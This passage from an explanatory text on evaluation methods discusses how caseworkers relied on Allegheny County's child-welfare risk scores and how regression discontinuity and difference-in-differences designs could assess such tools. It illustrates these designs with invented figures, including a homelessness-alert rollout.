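*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examines 14,475 reports for which both the displayed score and the correct score were known. Among reports with the same displayed score and similar recorded characteristics, screeners were 12.3 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, and 3.7 points less likely when it was too high. Screeners seem to have been much better at recognizing when a score understated the risk than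 when it overstated it, or more worried about missing a child in danger.

The screeners did take the score into account. Each additional point was associated with an increase of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. Experienced screeners handled the errors no better than newer ones, although in a larger set of reports the newer screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely.

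The 12.3 points probably overstate how well screeners corrected the errors. Suppose two reports both show a score of 10, but the second should show 15. Showing the correct score would raise the second report's predicted chance of an investigation by only 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 points, so even a perfect correction would not produce a 12.3-point increase. The likely reason for the larger increase is that the fault did not affect reports at random. Replacing a number with zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the reports with scores that were too low probably came from families with more in their records. Screeners might have investigated these families more often anyway.

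A fairer test of reliance would compare reports with the same correct score but different displayed scores. Suppose, again with invented figures, that staff investigate 50% of reports that correctly show 15 and 46% of similar reports that show 10 but should show 15. The display error would then have changed the decision in about 4% of cases. The families in the two groups would still need to have similar histories for this comparison to work.

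The fault also complicates comparisons by race, because reports about White children were more likely to show a score that was too high. After allowing for the errors, Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference between Black and White children in the chance of an investigation at the same displayed score. After the county fixed the fault, the adjusted gap was 0.7 points (standard error 0.9). Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimates imply a larger gap of about three points for the period after the launch, perhaps because Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the allegations in more detail.

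None of this shows whether the tool helped children. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of maltreatment and say that they studied patterns in decisions, not their quality. But *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, in its summary of the earlier study, says that a larger share of investigated reports led to services after the launch, and takes this as evidence that people with the tool did better than people alone or full automation. The claim about people alone rests on a before-and-after comparison, and the claim about full automation has even less support because the county never let the model decide by itself. Chouldechova worked on both studies of the fault and was earlier the lead author of a paper on the tool's development.

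### Cases on either side of a cut-off

When a service treats cases above a fixed score differently from those below it, evaluators can use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above that score with cases just below it. A family that narrowly reaches the Allegheny default is probably much like one that narrowly misses it, except that the county is more likely to investigate the first family.

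Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff investigate 48% of children just below the line and 60% of those just above it. Later, 10.0% of the first group and 9.4% of the second go to hospital with an injury. For every 100 children, the default has caused 12 more investigations and prevented 0.6 injuries. If it affects children only by causing investigations, each extra investigation prevents an average of 0.6 ÷ 12 = 0.05 injuries.

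The key assumption is that nothing else changes suddenly at the line. To check it, evaluators can compare the histories of families on both sides and look for an unusual number of cases just to one side, which would suggest that somebody is adjusting the scores. They also need the model's exact probabilities, because on a scale of 1 to 20, families who score 17 can be at noticeably lower risk than families who score 18. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they are using the Allegheny line to study the effects of investigations.

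Haim and Vaithianathan used the same method on a smaller question. On the screen in their county, each score had a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". They compared cases on either side of the four lines where the colour changed, and found no effect at most of them. Cases just inside the "very high" band were more likely to lead to an investigation, and to the more formal kind. Cases just above the line between "very low" and "low" were, unexpectedly, less likely to. With four lines and two outcomes, one or two odd results could easily be due to chance. The method also measures only the effect of the colour and label, since cases on both sides of each line had a score.

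A result from a cut-off applies only to cases with scores near it. If investigations help children with a score of 18, the county might reasonably consider lowering the cut-off to 17, but it would have learned almost nothing about children with a score of 5. This is a large limitation for a ranking tool because the tool affects cases at every score.

StreetLink could have used the method to evaluate automatic referral. If alerts scoring above 0.60 bypassed volunteer review, evaluators could compare how often teams found the person at 0.61 and at 0.59. A reordered queue has no such cutoff because volunteers may get further down it on some days than others. They might read every alert on a quiet day but stop at a score of 0.55 on a busy one, so an alert scoring 0.50 would get a same-day review only on the quiet day. Over a month, the chance of a same-day review would rise gradually with the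 score instead of jumping at any point. Evaluators could try using each day's stopping point as that day's cutoff, but only if volunteers worked strictly down the list and did not stop because the remaining alerts looked hopeless.

### Comparison with the randomised trials

In both Allegheny County and the Larimer County trial, scores did not greatly change how many families the agency investigated, but they affected different decisions. In Allegheny County, the effects were concentrated at high scores, as they were in the Northampton County trial. The teams in Larimer County seem to have chosen differently among children with similar scores. The Allegheny default could explain much of this difference, because the Colorado tools had none.

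Both kinds of study also suggest that a score can narrow racial gaps in investigations. The gap narrowed among low-scoring children in Larimer County and among high-scoring children in Allegheny County. The Larimer trial included very few Black children. The Allegheny study has far more data, but its small standard errors measure only the uncertainty due to chance, and would be just as small if the new home-visit rule had caused part of the change.

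The largest difference is in the outcomes measured. The observational studies used the agencies' own records of new reports, investigations, services and removals. In Larimer County, such records showed no clear effect, and the evidence of benefit came from hospital visits. A study in Allegheny County that used only the county's child protection records could miss a similar benefit. Its results could also reflect a change in the agency's behaviour rather than in children's safety, since a fall in removals may mean that children are safer or that the agency is leaving more of them in danger.

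### Areas that adopt the tool at different times

If StreetLink had introduced automatic referral in one area after another without a lottery, difference-in-differences would have been the best method. Areas that had not yet adopted the tool could have been the control group for those that had.

Evaluators must choose carefully which areas to compare. In the invented table below, teams find 15 people per 100 alerts without the tool. The tool helps them find two more people per 100 alerts in an area's first month of use and four more in its second, as teams get used to it.

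| Areas | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tool from November | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| B, tool from December | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| C, no tool yet | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Comparing B with C from November to December gives the correct effect for B's first month, (17 − 15) − (15 − 15) = 2. Comparing B with A gives (17 − 15) − (19 − 17) = 0, because A's gain from the tool is still growing. A standard regression that pools all the areas and months can include comparisons like the second one without making them obvious. Evaluators should use as controls only areas that do not yet have the tool, and estimate the effect separately for each month since adoption.

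Evaluators would also need to know why each area adopted the tool when it did. Suppose a manager signs up after an unusually bad October, when the team found only 12 people per 100 alerts, and in November the rate returns to its usual 15 without any help from the tool. The tool would appear to have raised the rate by three. Areas might also have joined when they received new money for outreach, as many did in 2018. At least a year of earlier figures would help reveal such patterns, and StreetLink already had monthly records for most areas. The evaluation would be more convincing if the timing had depended on something unrelated to rough sleeping, such as when an area's old software contract ended.

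The design, like a stepped-wedge trial, suits automatic referral better than a reordered queue. Randomizing the order in which areas joined would have cost almost nothing and made the rollout a stepped-wedge trial.
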